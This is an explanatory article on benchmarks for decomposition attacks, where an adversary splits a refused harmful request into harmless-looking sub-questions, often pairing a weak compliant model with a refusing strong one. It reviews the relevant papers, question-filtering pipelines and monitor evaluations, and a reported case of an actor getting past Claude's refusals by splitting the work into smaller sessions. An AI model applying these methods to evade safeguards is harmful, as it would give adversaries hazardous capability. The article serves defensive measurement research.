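# Measuring the hazardous knowledge an adversary gains by asking many harmless-looking questions

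## The threat and what a benchmark of it measures

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block suspicious questions or answers. A *decomposition attack* bypasses both safeguards. The adversary splits a harmful request into sub-questions that each look harmless, puts them to the model separately, and combines the answers. Unlike a *jailbreak*, which is a prompt built to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden, the attack never requires the model to break a rule. The attack is hard to measure because no single reply contains the harm.

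Suppose a company guards the recipe for Bluewick, a blue cordial that turns violet with lemon, foams with soda, and keeps for a year on the shelf without preservatives. A language model refuses to discuss the recipe, so an adversary asks it, in three separate conversations, which edible flower gives a blue dye that acid turns violet, which plant extract bottlers use to make soft drinks foam, and how much sugar keeps mould from growing in a syrup. Cooks and students ask such questions every day. The adversary never asks for the recipe, but the three answers and the bottle's label together reveal most of it.

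In experiments, language models fill every role. The *decomposer* writes the sub-questions. The *target model*, which is capable and safety-trained, answers them, and the *composer* turns the answers into a final result. The decomposer and composer are usually the same *weak model*, which is less capable than the target and complies with any request. It represents whatever the adversary already has.

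### Why an adversary would use two models

An adversary who has a weak model that never refuses can still benefit from a more capable target model that does. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) explains why. Many harmful tasks consist of a hard part that is innocent and an easy part that is harmful. The target model will do the hard part and the weak model can do the easy part. Neither completes the whole task alone, because the target model refuses it and the weak model lacks the ability.

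Jones and colleagues use a general threat model. The adversary has a set of models and a yes-or-no test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o is the harmful product it wants. At each turn it reads the transcript so far, picks a model and a prompt, and receives an output. It wins once an output passes the test and loses after N failed turns. The adversary must also be bounded, meaning it cannot make the product itself. An unbounded adversary would "succeed" with any model, if only by having the model copy out the finished text.

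They tried four tasks. In two of them a person worked out the split beforehand. For program code with a deliberate security hole, the target model wrote a sound program and the weak model edited the hole in. For explicit images, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew an innocent scene, which an older open model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, then altered. The other two tasks were scripts for breaking into computers and tweets meant to sour particular readers on a politician. There the weak model did the splitting: it wrote three harmless tasks related to the real one, the target model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples when it attempted the real thing. (This is looser than the Bluewick case, since the three tasks are cousins of the request and not pieces of it.)

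Jones and colleagues compared each combination with two single-model attempts, one in which a model tried the whole task at once and one in which the same model did both halves. The table shows one pairing per task: Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus for the code, Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 for the images, and Mixtral 8x7B with Claude 3 Opus for the scripts. Each single-model result in the table is the better of that model's two results.

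| Task | Weak model alone | Target model alone | Both together | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw (300 items) | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% | GPT-4 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (100 items) | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% | The researchers, blind to each image's origin |
| Hacking scripts (130 items) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% | GPT-4 |

The tweet experiment is the weakest of the four because GPT-4 also simulated the readers, using the histories of accounts tied to a Russian disinformation operation. Combining the two models still beat using either alone, by 5% when the tweets had to work on one simulated reader and by 33% when they had to work on two at once.

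The attempts in which one model did both halves test whether splitting the task helps by itself. Mistral 7B, another weak model, produced working flawed code 24.3% of the time in one go, 17.0% when it did both halves itself, and 49.7% when Claude 3 Opus did the first half, so the improvement came from the second model rather than the split. Mixtral gained much less, going from 25.3% alone to 31.3% with Opus, and it fell to 24.3% with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. With the same target model and the same tasks, the gain from Opus is about 39 points for one weak model and 6 for Mixtral, so a good part of any such result comes from the researcher's choice of weak model.

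The judging is the other weakness. Paying security experts to label all 12,000 code outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to tell whether a program was right without a model's help. Jones and colleagues reply that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading noise to explain. That is probably true of random errors, but a judge that mistook polished code for working code would favour the combination, whose first draft came from Claude.

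### What a refusal rate leaves out

Safety tests usually report either the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make it return forbidden text. A model could score perfectly on both measures by refusing a hundred differently worded requests for the Bluewick recipe, while an adversary still pieced the recipe together from its answers to harmless-looking questions.

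*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to what testers assume the adversary wants. A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each question has a set of forbidden replies, which both sides know, and the adversary scores one if the model's reply is in the set and zero otherwise. The model is secure if it never gives a forbidden reply. An *inferential adversary* wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question. It starts with some belief about the answer, asks the model questions of its own choosing, and scores by how far its belief has moved towards the answers that count as forbidden knowledge. It scores nothing for becoming more certain of a permitted answer.

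Some attacks that spread over many messages still belong to the first kind. A multi-turn jailbreak, for example, leads the model by small steps to a forbidden reply, which an output filter can catch. A decomposition attack involves no forbidden reply, so the filter has nothing to catch. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to data privacy, where organisations once thought that removing names from records was enough, until researchers showed that an unusual combination of the remaining details could still identify a person.

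On the inferential view, leakage depends on what the adversary already knows as well as on the target model. A curious stranger would learn a great deal from the replies about dye, foam and sugar, while a retired Bluewick chemist would learn nothing. The tester therefore has to specify the adversary's prior knowledge in order to measure leakage.

A model that refuses most harmful questions can still leak many of the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with fifty multiple-choice biology questions. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, answered only 1.3% correctly when asked directly, because it refused most of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised that to 18.7%. A decomposition attack reached 45.3%, and 50.6% with more sub-questions and a decomposer trained for the job, though GPT-5 answered only about 48% of the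 sub-questions. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, the best jailbreak did better than the better decomposition attack, reaching 88.7% against 82.0%. Jones and colleagues had also acknowledged that stronger jailbreaks might beat their combinations on some tasks. Decomposition seems to matter most where refusal training works best, so that is also where a refusal rate is least informative.

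The pattern also occurs outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an actor in Iran who used free accounts to develop spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside the country. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The actor then broke the projects into ordinary-looking web-development jobs, and Anthropic admits that its safeguards performed less consistently when the work was split across later, smaller sessions. The same document describes a developer of military targeting software in China who ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. An adversary with two models is therefore at least plausible, though the Iranian actor was building software, not asking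 the kind of biology question that Brown and colleagues put to their models.

A benchmark is meant to measure how much an adversary gains from a model, but Anthropic gives no estimate of what the Iranian actor could have built without Claude. The gain can be zero, as it may have been in the case that OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes. Russian-speaking criminals were refused when they asked for malicious code outright, so they collected innocent-looking building blocks instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave them any capability they could not have had from public sources, though it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the case shows that an adversary can split a request successfully and gain little by it.

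### The quantities and the parts

The *misuse rate* is the share of a benchmark's harmful tasks that the adversary completes correctly. The *baseline* is the share the adversary completes without the target model's help, in most designs by using the weak model alone. *Uplift* is the misuse rate with the target model's help minus the baseline. Suppose a benchmark holds 100 secret drink recipes, and a weak model works out 12 of them unaided and 47 after questioning the target model. The misuse rate is 47%, the baseline is 12% and the uplift is 35 percentage points. Reporting only the 47% would attribute to the target model 12 recipes that the adversary could work out without it.

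To arrive at such figures, the builder of a benchmark has to supply six things:

1. Questions that an adversary would want answered and that the target model refuses when someone asks them outright.
2. A ground truth, meaning the reference answer or condition against which to check the assembled answer. For Bluewick it is the recipe in the maker's safe. Where the task is to bring something about and not to find something out, the ground truth is an *end-state*, a harmful result whose presence or absence the tester can check.
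3. A simulated adversary: a decomposer and a composer, with a limit on how many questions they may ask.
4. A score, which turns the comparison with the ground truth into a number. It may record right or wrong, or a degree of belief, or the preference of a *judge model*, a language model that grades free text.
5. A baseline.
6. A test of covertness, to find out whether someone watching the questions would have noticed. An adversary who needs forty questions that mention Bluewick by name may get the recipe and lose the account.

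A weakness in any one of these makes the result unreliable, often in a way that isn't visible in the headline number. For instance, if the questions are too easy, the weak model answers them without help, and the measured uplift is near zero however much the target model reveals.

### From mosaic prompts to the benchmarks of 2026

*LLM Censorship* (2023), by David Glukhov, Ilia Shumailov and others, described the threat before it was measured. In what the paper called "Mosaic Prompts", a user collects permitted outputs from independent conversations and combines them into a forbidden one. This requires the user to know how the pieces fit together. The paper concluded that no filter on a model's outputs could guarantee safety without severely restricting the model's usefulness, and that developers should borrow from computer security by controlling access and monitoring users.

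Measurement began in mid-2024 with two papers a few weeks apart. Jones and colleagues measured whether the adversary ended up with a harmful product, and did not monitor the questions. Glukhov and colleagues measured knowledge, using biology and chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice set that serves as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Because the answer options were fixed, they could measure how much probability the adversary's model gave the correct one before and after it questioned the target. They condensed the change into a score called *impermissible information leakage*. They also put a safety filter on the target model's inputs and outputs and counted how often each attack triggered it, an early test of covertness. Their decomposition attack caused more leakage than PAIR, an established automated jailbreak,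 and triggered the filter less often, though the difference in leakage was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons.

Brown and colleagues objected to the tasks in both papers because frontier models answered some without refusing and others needed a person to check the result. In June 2025 they released Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), a pipeline that generates questions and keeps those that are hard for weak models, refused by guarded ones, and answerable by a *helpful-only model*, a capable model without refusal training. BSD measures uplift and detectability on the same questions, which by their account no automated evaluation had done before. The GPT-5 results come from a later revision of the paper.

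Work in 2026 has moved towards longer tasks and towards defence. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduced DecompBench, a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its harmful tasks were built by combining individually neutral capabilities from a catalogue, so that each task could likely be split into harmless steps. It too required that a weak model fail at the undivided task. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) studied fragments that an adversary scatters over separate sessions and recombines outside the model. It scores the result by pairwise win rates, in which a judge model picks the more capable of two answers. It cautions that these rates measure relative uplift within one experimental pipeline and do not establish how common the attack is in deployment.

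*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026) scores monitors that watch for such attacks. Its decomposition track has a harder portion of 582 harmful traces with benign requests inserted among the other requests. Every monitoring method compared had lower recall (the share of harmful traces it flags) on that portion, but the drop was at most five percentage points.

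## Choosing questions that are hard, refused and answerable

A benchmark for decomposition attacks needs a set of dangerous questions, and the easiest way to get one is to reuse a published set. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) looked at several for *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, the first version of their paper on BSD, and found none suitable. Most of the questions their own pipeline generates are also unusable.

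### Why existing question sets fall short

WMDP is the natural place to start, since it covers the right subjects and anyone can download it. Academics and technical consultants wrote it, at a cost of over $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). They first worked out how a language model might help someone developing a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. They then wrote four-option questions about what that person would need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The March 2024 version has 4,157 questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry), and the conference version has 3,668.

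Li and colleagues collected what they call "precursors, neighbors, and components" of hazardous knowledge, because they meant to publish the set and the most dangerous questions would have helped the people they were worried about. They immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and lawyers helped to check the set against American export controls. If Bluewick were the secret, a set built this way would ask how plant dyes react to acid and leave out anything specific to the recipe.

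That design suits WMDP's intended purpose of testing *unlearning*, the removal of a whole field of knowledge from a trained model. A model that does badly on the neighbouring questions probably lacks the dangerous knowledge as well. Li and colleagues add that the reverse does not hold, because a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows to make a weapon.

The same caution makes WMDP a poor test of decomposition attacks. Brown and colleagues put WMDP to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Anthropic models with strong safety training, and the models answered over 99.9% of the questions without refusing. An adversary can therefore ask such a model the questions directly. When Brown and colleagues ran a decomposition attack on WMDP's biology questions, the adversary got fewer right than it did by asking the target model directly. This is the main reason they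 reject WMDP as a test of the attack, and it is relevant to Glukhov and colleagues' results, which are based on WMDP questions.

WMDP's biology questions are also not very hard. In Li and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 65.5% of them correctly and the larger Yi-34B answered 76.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Li and colleagues say that some of the questions cover knowledge an unskilled person can readily find online. Surprisingly, the two models did about as well on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had held back as too sensitive to publish, so the more dangerous questions were not harder, at least in this sample.

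HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, is unsuitable simply because it is too easy. Brown and colleagues first reported that Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model they use as their main weak model, completed more than 90% of its tasks with minimal prompting. In the later revision of their paper, they report that weak models score above 80% on the relevant subsets. Even if a weak model scored only 80% on its own, a target model that revealed all its knowledge could raise that score by at most 20 percentage points.

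Questions that are merely difficult don't help either. Brown and colleagues also tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search won't answer them. None of the GPQA questions or standard jailbreak requests were both hard enough and refused.

### The three criteria

Each of BSD's three criteria, that a question be hard, refused and answerable, rules out a different misreading of the final score.

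Unless the questions are hard for the weak model, the benchmark can't reliably tell target models apart. If the weak model can already name 80 of 100 secret recipes, a target model that leaks all of the other 20 produces an uplift of 20 points, and one that leaks half of them produces 10. The first model leaks twice as much as the second, but their scores differ by only 10 points, a difference that noise could easily hide if the list of questions is short.

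If guarded models don't refuse the questions, the benchmark measures the target model's knowledge without testing its safeguards. This happened in Brown and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's o3-mini, which turned out to routinely answer their finished questions when asked directly. Six attacks on it, four jailbreaks and two versions of decomposition, all scored between 81.2% and 86.1%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refuses most of the questions, the same attacks scored between 20.7% and 46.7%. Someone who saw only the o3-mini results would conclude that the choice of attack hardly matters.

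Answerability is the easiest of the three criteria to neglect, because a question with no right answer still passes the other two tests. The weak model fails to answer it, and the guarded model refuses to. When the adversary later fails too, the result wrongly suggests that the target model had the answer and withheld it.

A wrong answer key is worse, because the difficulty test selects for it. Suppose the key for a Bluewick question names the wrong flower. A weak model that names the right flower is marked wrong on every run, so the question enters the benchmark as a hard one, and an adversary who later works out the right answer scores zero on it. Some check on the answers therefore has to come before the difficulty test.

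### From 4,800 candidates to 50

BSD's pipeline applies the criteria in four steps, and models do the work in all of them.

1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrites a WMDP question into a more dangerous one on the same topic.
2. Several strong models answer the new question, and it survives if they all choose the same option. Their agreement stands in for a verified answer.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the question, which survives if the model refuses.
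4. Two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, attempt it, and it survives if they get it wrong in at least four runs out of five.

A Bluewick version might begin with a harmless question about which of four edible flowers yields a blue dye. The rewritten question asks which of four treatments keeps the dye in Bluewick from fading during its year on the shelf. This question goes into the benchmark because three strong models pick the same treatment, a guarded model refuses to discuss the recipe, and the weak models pick the wrong treatment four times in five.

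(Brown and colleagues call GPT-4.1 "unaligned" in its role as question writer. It is an ordinary commercial model, and in one of their later experiments it serves as the guarded target.)

They report how many biology questions were left after each step. The percentages in the table follow from their counts.

| Step | Biology questions left | Share surviving the step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 rewrites WMDP questions | 4,800 | |
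| Strong models all agree on the answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses | 1,227 | 30% |
| Weak models fail at least four runs in five | 50 | 4% |

About one candidate question in a hundred passes all the filters, and some filters remove far more questions than others. Rewriting made the questions more likely to be refused but mostly failed to make them hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 30% of the rewritten questions that reached it, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the originals.

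A model that guesses at random among four options has about a 63% chance of being wrong in at least four runs out of five. (If each of the two weak models had to fail separately, the figure would be about 40%.) So if the weak models had only been guessing, roughly half of the 1,227 refused questions would have survived the last step, but only 4% did. For nearly all of the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused as too dangerous, the small open models could either recall the answer or infer it from the options. A benchmark that stopped after the refusal step would have consisted mostly of questions an adversary could answer with a small open model.

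The count of candidates is less certain than the table suggests. In an appendix, Brown and colleagues describe three rounds of generation:

| Round | Candidates | Questions kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology questions as seeds | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% |
| Ten further topics | 2,000 | 26 | 1.3% |
| Final round | 2,500 | 16 | 0.6% |
| Total | 7,500 | 57 | 0.8% |

Brown and colleagues then removed the seven questions that most resembled others, which left 50. The main text also reports 50 questions, but it starts from 4,800 candidates, whereas the three rounds total 7,500 and no combination of them adds up to 4,800. Perhaps they removed duplicates or malformed questions before counting, though they don't mention doing so. The discrepancy matters little, since it changes the overall survival rate only from about 1% to about 0.7%, but anyone building a similar set should plan for the larger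 number of candidates.

In the second round, the most useful part of that appendix, Brown and colleagues listed ten plausibly harmful areas of biology that the earlier questions had missed, asked GPT-4.1 for questions in those areas, and more than doubled the yield. WMDP's topics may be well covered in the text that small models learn from. If so, the choice of topic matters more than the instruction to make a question more dangerous.

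The same pipeline also produced 15 cybersecurity questions. The target models helped the weak model less on these than on the biology questions, which Brown and colleagues attribute partly to refusals being much rarer across all the models. Yet all 15 questions had passed the refusal step. A refusal by Claude 3.5 Sonnet is evidently weak evidence that other companies' models will refuse the same question in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same things.

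### Checking that the questions are hard

Two weak models might fail a question because it is confusing or requires trivia they happen to lack, rather than because the biology is hard. To check for this, Brown and colleagues examined whether models that are good at biology in general also do well on BSD.

They chose ten models that rarely refuse, since a model that refuses scores badly however much it knows. They collected each model's results on biology questions from WMDP, the general knowledge test MMLU, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks such as planning a cloning experiment or reading the literature. As a measure of general ability in biology, they used the first principal component of these scores, the weighted mix that accounts for the largest part of the differences between models. They then compared the models' ranking on this measure with their ranking on a given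 question set, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.94 for BSD and 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. With ten models, a correlation of 0.11 is indistinguishable from none. A second analysis mapped the question sets by how similarly the models performed on them, and BSD was near the LAB-Bench research tasks and far from WMDP.

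The design of the pipeline probably accounts for some of this striking contrast. BSD keeps questions on which strong models agree and weak models fail. Any set chosen that way will tend to rank strong models above weak ones, even if the questions are badly worded. The test would be more convincing if it used only models that lie between the two groups in ability. WMDP's figure may be low because capable models all score well on it, so the order among them is mostly chance. Still, the result counts against the worry that BSD is random trivia, because scores on trivia would not correlate so closely with skill at research tasks.

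### How the filters age

Every filter in the pipeline depends on particular models, and models change. The refusal filter can become outdated because developers may loosen or tighten their models' restrictions. OpenAI's o3 refused over 90% of the BSD questions, although it wasn't used to select them. GPT-5 later refused most of them too, but o3-mini did not.

A benchmark's questions get easier as models improve. In the revision of their paper, Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with four much larger open models, which could answer many of the questions unaided. Qwen2.5-72B got 68% right and Qwen3-235B got 73%. Qwen3-235B still scored 73% when it ran a decomposition attack on GPT-5, so the uplift was zero. Llama-3.1-405B got only 34% right unaided, but Brown and colleagues attribute this to its refusals, which an adversary can remove from an open model with modest additional training.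 BSD therefore already has much less room to show uplift for an adversary who has the best open model of the day.

The remedy is to keep the pipeline and replace the questions. Brown and colleagues did this once, to get easier questions. They wanted to test an attack that requires access to the target model's internal workings, so they used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the target. They replaced the filter model with the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B and obtained 126 biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40% on these when asked directly and 84% under a decomposition attack.

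Filtering with stronger "weak" models would be harder. The small models of 2024 already eliminated 96% of the questions that reached them, and stronger ones would eliminate more. The model that writes the questions would also need knowledge that the new "weak" model lacks. Scores on the old and new question sets would not be comparable, so a developer tracking whether its models were becoming safer from year to year would have to rerun every old model on the new questions.

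### Odd questions and restricted access

The pipeline doesn't include review by a biologist, whereas at least two experts checked each question in WMDP. The fifty questions the pipeline keeps out of several thousand are also bound to be unusual, and some may have been kept because of a quirk in the wording.

GPT-4.1 was instructed to make each question more unsafe, and an easy way to do that is to state a bad purpose. One of the two rewritten cyber questions that Brown and colleagues print does so in its opening words. A guarded model may then refuse because of the purpose, but still supply the same knowledge when no bad purpose is stated. For example, it might decline to say how a thief of the Bluewick recipe should keep the dye from fading, but tell a home cook how to keep a flower dye from fading. The benchmark would record this as a success for decomposition, even though simply removing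 the purpose would have worked as well. Putting each question to the target model again without its stated purpose would show how many of the 50 are of this kind.

Automatically generated material has had faults in other benchmarks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* used a pipeline to expand 582 harmful tasks, each already divided into steps, into full conversations, and a rater found no concretely harmful action in 34 of them. In the benchmark's harder portion, 94 of the 582 conversations contain two nearly identical user messages in a row. Neither fault ruins a set of that size, but in a set of 50 questions each bad question moves the score by 2 percentage points, and each bad question among the 15 on cyber moves the cyber score by almost 7.

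Outsiders can't easily look for such faults in BSD, because Brown and colleagues do not release the full set. Researchers who request it must describe their intended study, give an affiliation, explain how they will store the data and promise not to pass it on. Access is restricted because the pipeline is designed to produce questions that AI companies have judged too dangerous to answer. The restriction may also keep the questions out of the training data for new models, which would otherwise find them easier. But readers of the paper have to take the quality of the questions largely on trust. Running the published pipeline again would produce different questions, and nobody could run it in its original form once a company withdrew one of the models it uses.

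This problem has no complete solution, because the questions that can safely be published are mostly the ones that models will answer. A partial solution may be to follow Li and colleagues, who published their milder questions, withheld 122 sensitive ones, and reported that models performed similarly on both. This would let outsiders inspect at least some of the questions, although for a benchmark like BSD, models would also have to refuse the public ones.

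### Question sets of 2026

Of the sets that appeared in 2026, DecompBench is the most similar to BSD, though success on its agent tasks depends on taking actions as well as on knowledge. *Hidden in Plain Sight* compares how often models refuse a task when it is given whole and when it is split into pieces. Some of the largest drops in refusal occurred in closed, safety-trained models. The open Qwen3-Coder-30B showed a smaller drop, partly because it refused little to begin with. BSD's refusal criterion addresses the same problem, since splitting a task can't reduce refusals if the model doesn't refuse the whole task.

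Answerability is also a problem for agent benchmarks. The agents usually failed at divided tasks because they couldn't operate the services involved, and seldom because they refused. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect a lack of skill, which the next generation of models is likely to overcome, and give a false impression of safety in the meantime.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* uses a much larger set of 600 harmful goals, 50 of them about bioterrorism. A model breaks each goal into exactly five questions, and a second pass rewrites the questions under a prompt that stresses safety. Two target models answer the same five questions, and four judge models compare the assembled answers without being told which target model produced each. These comparisons need no reference answers, so it is far easier to assemble 600 goals than to find 50 questions like BSD's, but the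 judges will pick a winner even when both answers are wrong.

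## Defining a harmful result that can be checked

Once a benchmark's builder has chosen the questions, someone has to decide what counts as a successful answer. When the knowledge is ordinary, a tester can look the answer up or try it out. For example, a tester could check a recipe for Bluewick by mixing the cordial, adding lemon and seeing whether it turns violet. But nobody can safely check instructions for a biological weapon by following them.

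Hazardous knowledge also has no sharp boundary. Schools teach that acid changes the colour of many plant dyes, while the amount of one dye in Bluewick is a trade secret. Many increasingly specific facts lie between the two, and the secret doesn't begin at any particular one. An incomplete answer can be dangerous too. A rival who has learned which flower and which foaming extract the maker uses can find the right amount of sugar in a few afternoons of tasting, but a benchmark that requires the whole recipe would count that rival as a failure.

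### Two formal definitions

Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible knowledge through pairs of questions and answers. Q is the set of questions that a malicious adversary wants answered. For each question q in Q, A_q is the set of answers that would give the adversary impermissible knowledge. If q asks for malicious code, A_q contains every text that includes such code, which is too many to list because programmers can write the same program in countless ways. If q is multiple-choice, the possible answers are limited to the options given, and A_q contains only the correct one.

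*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* defines a harmful result by the final output. A composer C combines the answers from k separate sessions, x₁ to xₖ, into an output z = C(x₁, …, xₖ), and F is the set of forbidden outputs. The *composed risk* is the probability that z is in F, averaged over the sets of questions the adversary might ask. If a composer given a model's answers about dye, foam and sugar writes a usable Bluewick recipe in 30 of 100 attempts, the composed risk is 0.3.

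The definitions treat partial progress differently. Glukhov and colleagues measure an adversary's belief in the right answer, so they can give partial credit to one who goes from 25% sure to 60% sure. Under the definition that uses F, an output is either in F or outside it, so a recipe that lacks only the sugar must be classified as one or the other.

The paper that introduces F also proves a theorem about composed risk. Let R be the risk with the deployed model, and R* the risk with an ideal model that has learned the answers implicit in its training data perfectly. Let Δᵢ be the deployed model's excess loss on question i, which measures how far its probabilities for the possible answers are from the ideal ones. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Then

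|R − R*| ≤ √((Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / 2)

In the proof, the excess losses add up over the k answers because the sessions are independent. Passing the answers through a composer cannot increase the total. By Pinsker's inequality, this total limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two models. So if the training data contain the scattered ingredients of a forbidden output, a model with a low enough excess loss has nearly the same composed risk as the ideal model. Larger models usually have lower excess loss.

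This guarantee is probably uninformative in practice. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if the total excess loss is below 2 nats. For five answers of 60 tokens (words or fragments of words) each, the excess loss must average less than 0.007 nats per token, which is probably a closer fit than any real model achieves.

The theorem also holds for any set F, including a set of harmless outputs, so it can't be used to decide which outputs are harmful.

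### Who draws the boundary

Glukhov and colleagues describe impermissible knowledge as what people would consider dangerous or otherwise undesirable for someone to know, but they don't specify whose opinion counts. Their experiments assume that the correct answer to a WMDP question is impermissible, and use only the questions that Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, flags as unsafe. WMDP's writers and Meta's filter therefore determine what counts as impermissible. This is awkward because WMDP's experts had cleared these "impermissible" answers for release.

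In BSD, Brown and colleagues treat a question as harmful if Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refuses it, so Anthropic in effect decides what counts as harmful. This suits the researchers' purpose of testing whether an adversary can get around a company's safeguards, but it also counts a harmless question as harmful when Claude refuses it unnecessarily.

The larger experiment in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* does not specify F. Its list of 600 harmful goals gives equal weight to twelve fields and includes both exam cheating and bioterrorism. Someone has to choose which harms to count and how to weight them, but a reader who doesn't know who chose can't tell what a misuse rate measures.

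### What testers check instead

Testers can't use hazardous knowledge to see whether it works, so they check a substitute. The table applies five kinds of ground truth to Bluewick.

| Ground truth | Bluewick version | What a pass verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written multiple-choice key | Which of these four flowers gives the dye? | The adversary chose the option that an expert marked as correct |
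| Agreement among strong models | The same question, with the answer on which three models agree | The adversary chose the option that the models prefer |
| Expert rubric for free text | A drinks chemist's list of points that a full recipe must contain | The adversary's text contains those points |
| Harmless withheld target | An invented cordial whose ingredients appear in a model's training text, but whose recipe does not | The model finds the unseen recipe probable |
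| State of a software environment | The recipe file now sits in an outside folder | The change took place |

A multiple-choice key is easy to apply, and any two testers will give the same mark. But it tests whether the adversary can recognise an answer, and the printed options are a large hint. In one of the two example decompositions that Brown and colleagues print, each of the three sub-questions asks about a different answer option, so the weak model only has to compare the replies. A real rival would have to find Bluewick's flower among thousands before asking anything about it. Each question also covers a single fact, while a real project needs many facts that fit together.

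Checking answers by agreement among models takes even less work, because no expert has to write the key. In BSD, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 vote on the answers. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of the questions. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, fewer than 1 in 500 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If they all make the same mistakes, they will always agree, and 1 in 5 of those answers will be wrong. We can't tell from the votes alone which case is closer to the truth, but models that learned from much the same public text probably share many errors.

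Even a few errors shared by the three voters would matter a great deal in BSD, because a question with a wrong answer key is especially likely to pass the difficulty filter. If the voters share an error on 1% of the 1,227 questions that reach the filter, about 12 questions with wrong keys are among the candidates for 50 places.

The attack results are some evidence that the answer keys are mostly correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not vote on the keys, but under the best jailbreak it chose the key's answer almost 90% of the time. Either at most about a tenth of the keys are wrong, or Gemini makes the same errors as the voters.

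GPT-4.1 is both one of the voters and the target model in the experiment that varies the number of sub-questions. The answer key for that experiment therefore consists of the target's own answers, and an adversary who extracts a mistake from GPT-4.1 earns a point for it. Requiring unanimity also limits how hard the questions can be, because a question enters the set only if all three voters settle on the same answer. The set therefore tends to exclude knowledge that only the best model has, which is the knowledge an adversary has most reason to seek from that model.

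A rubric avoids the hints that multiple-choice options give. An expert lists what a complete answer must contain, the adversary writes an answer freely, and a grader checks it against the list. But a rubric detailed enough to catch a missing step is itself a full set of instructions, so the test's builder has to restrict access to it. An answer may also lose points for using a workable method that the expert didn't think of.

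Partial marks are also hard to interpret. Suppose the Bluewick rubric gives three points each for the flower and the foaming extract, and two each for the sugar and the order of mixing. A text that gets only the order wrong earns 8 out of 10, even though the cordial may come out brown. Naming just the flower and the extract earns 6, even though a trained drinks chemist needs nothing more.

The judge models in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* worked from a much looser rubric, which described practical help towards a goal as goal-directed information, concrete detail, fragments joined into a usable whole, and less difficulty in carrying out the plan. None of these is correctness, although a wrong answer should in principle reduce the difficulty less. The paper says that experts would have to review the outputs, under suitable safeguards, before the scores could support claims about real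 harmful capability. (How reliably judge models grade free text is a question about scoring.)

### Withholding a harmless target

A tester can avoid both the danger and the doubtful answer key by choosing a harmless target and controlling what the model learns about it. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* does this in a separate experiment, which trains small models from scratch to test whether a model can assemble instructions missing from its training data out of facts that appear there separately.

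The researchers took 100 how-to instructions from the website WikiHow. They told a language model, Gemma 3 27B, to break each into single facts and preserve every quantity, tool, warning and ordering that mattered. They mixed these facts, but not the original instructions, into a collection of ordinary web text. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on the mixture. All had three layers and differed only in width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. The widths ranged from 32 to 512.

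The researchers tested these models by feeding them each withheld instruction one token at a time, without asking any questions. At each step, they recorded the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower score means the model predicted the unseen instruction better. Scores fell during training, and wider models reached lower scores.

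Wider models predict all text better, so the experiment needed a control. The paper describes it in two ways that don't match. According to the main text, the control is a second set of 100 WikiHow instructions, whose supporting facts also went into the training data at the same places. The models predicted the original targets better than these controls, and the gap grew with width. But if both sets had supporting facts, the gap might exist only because the original targets were easier to predict.

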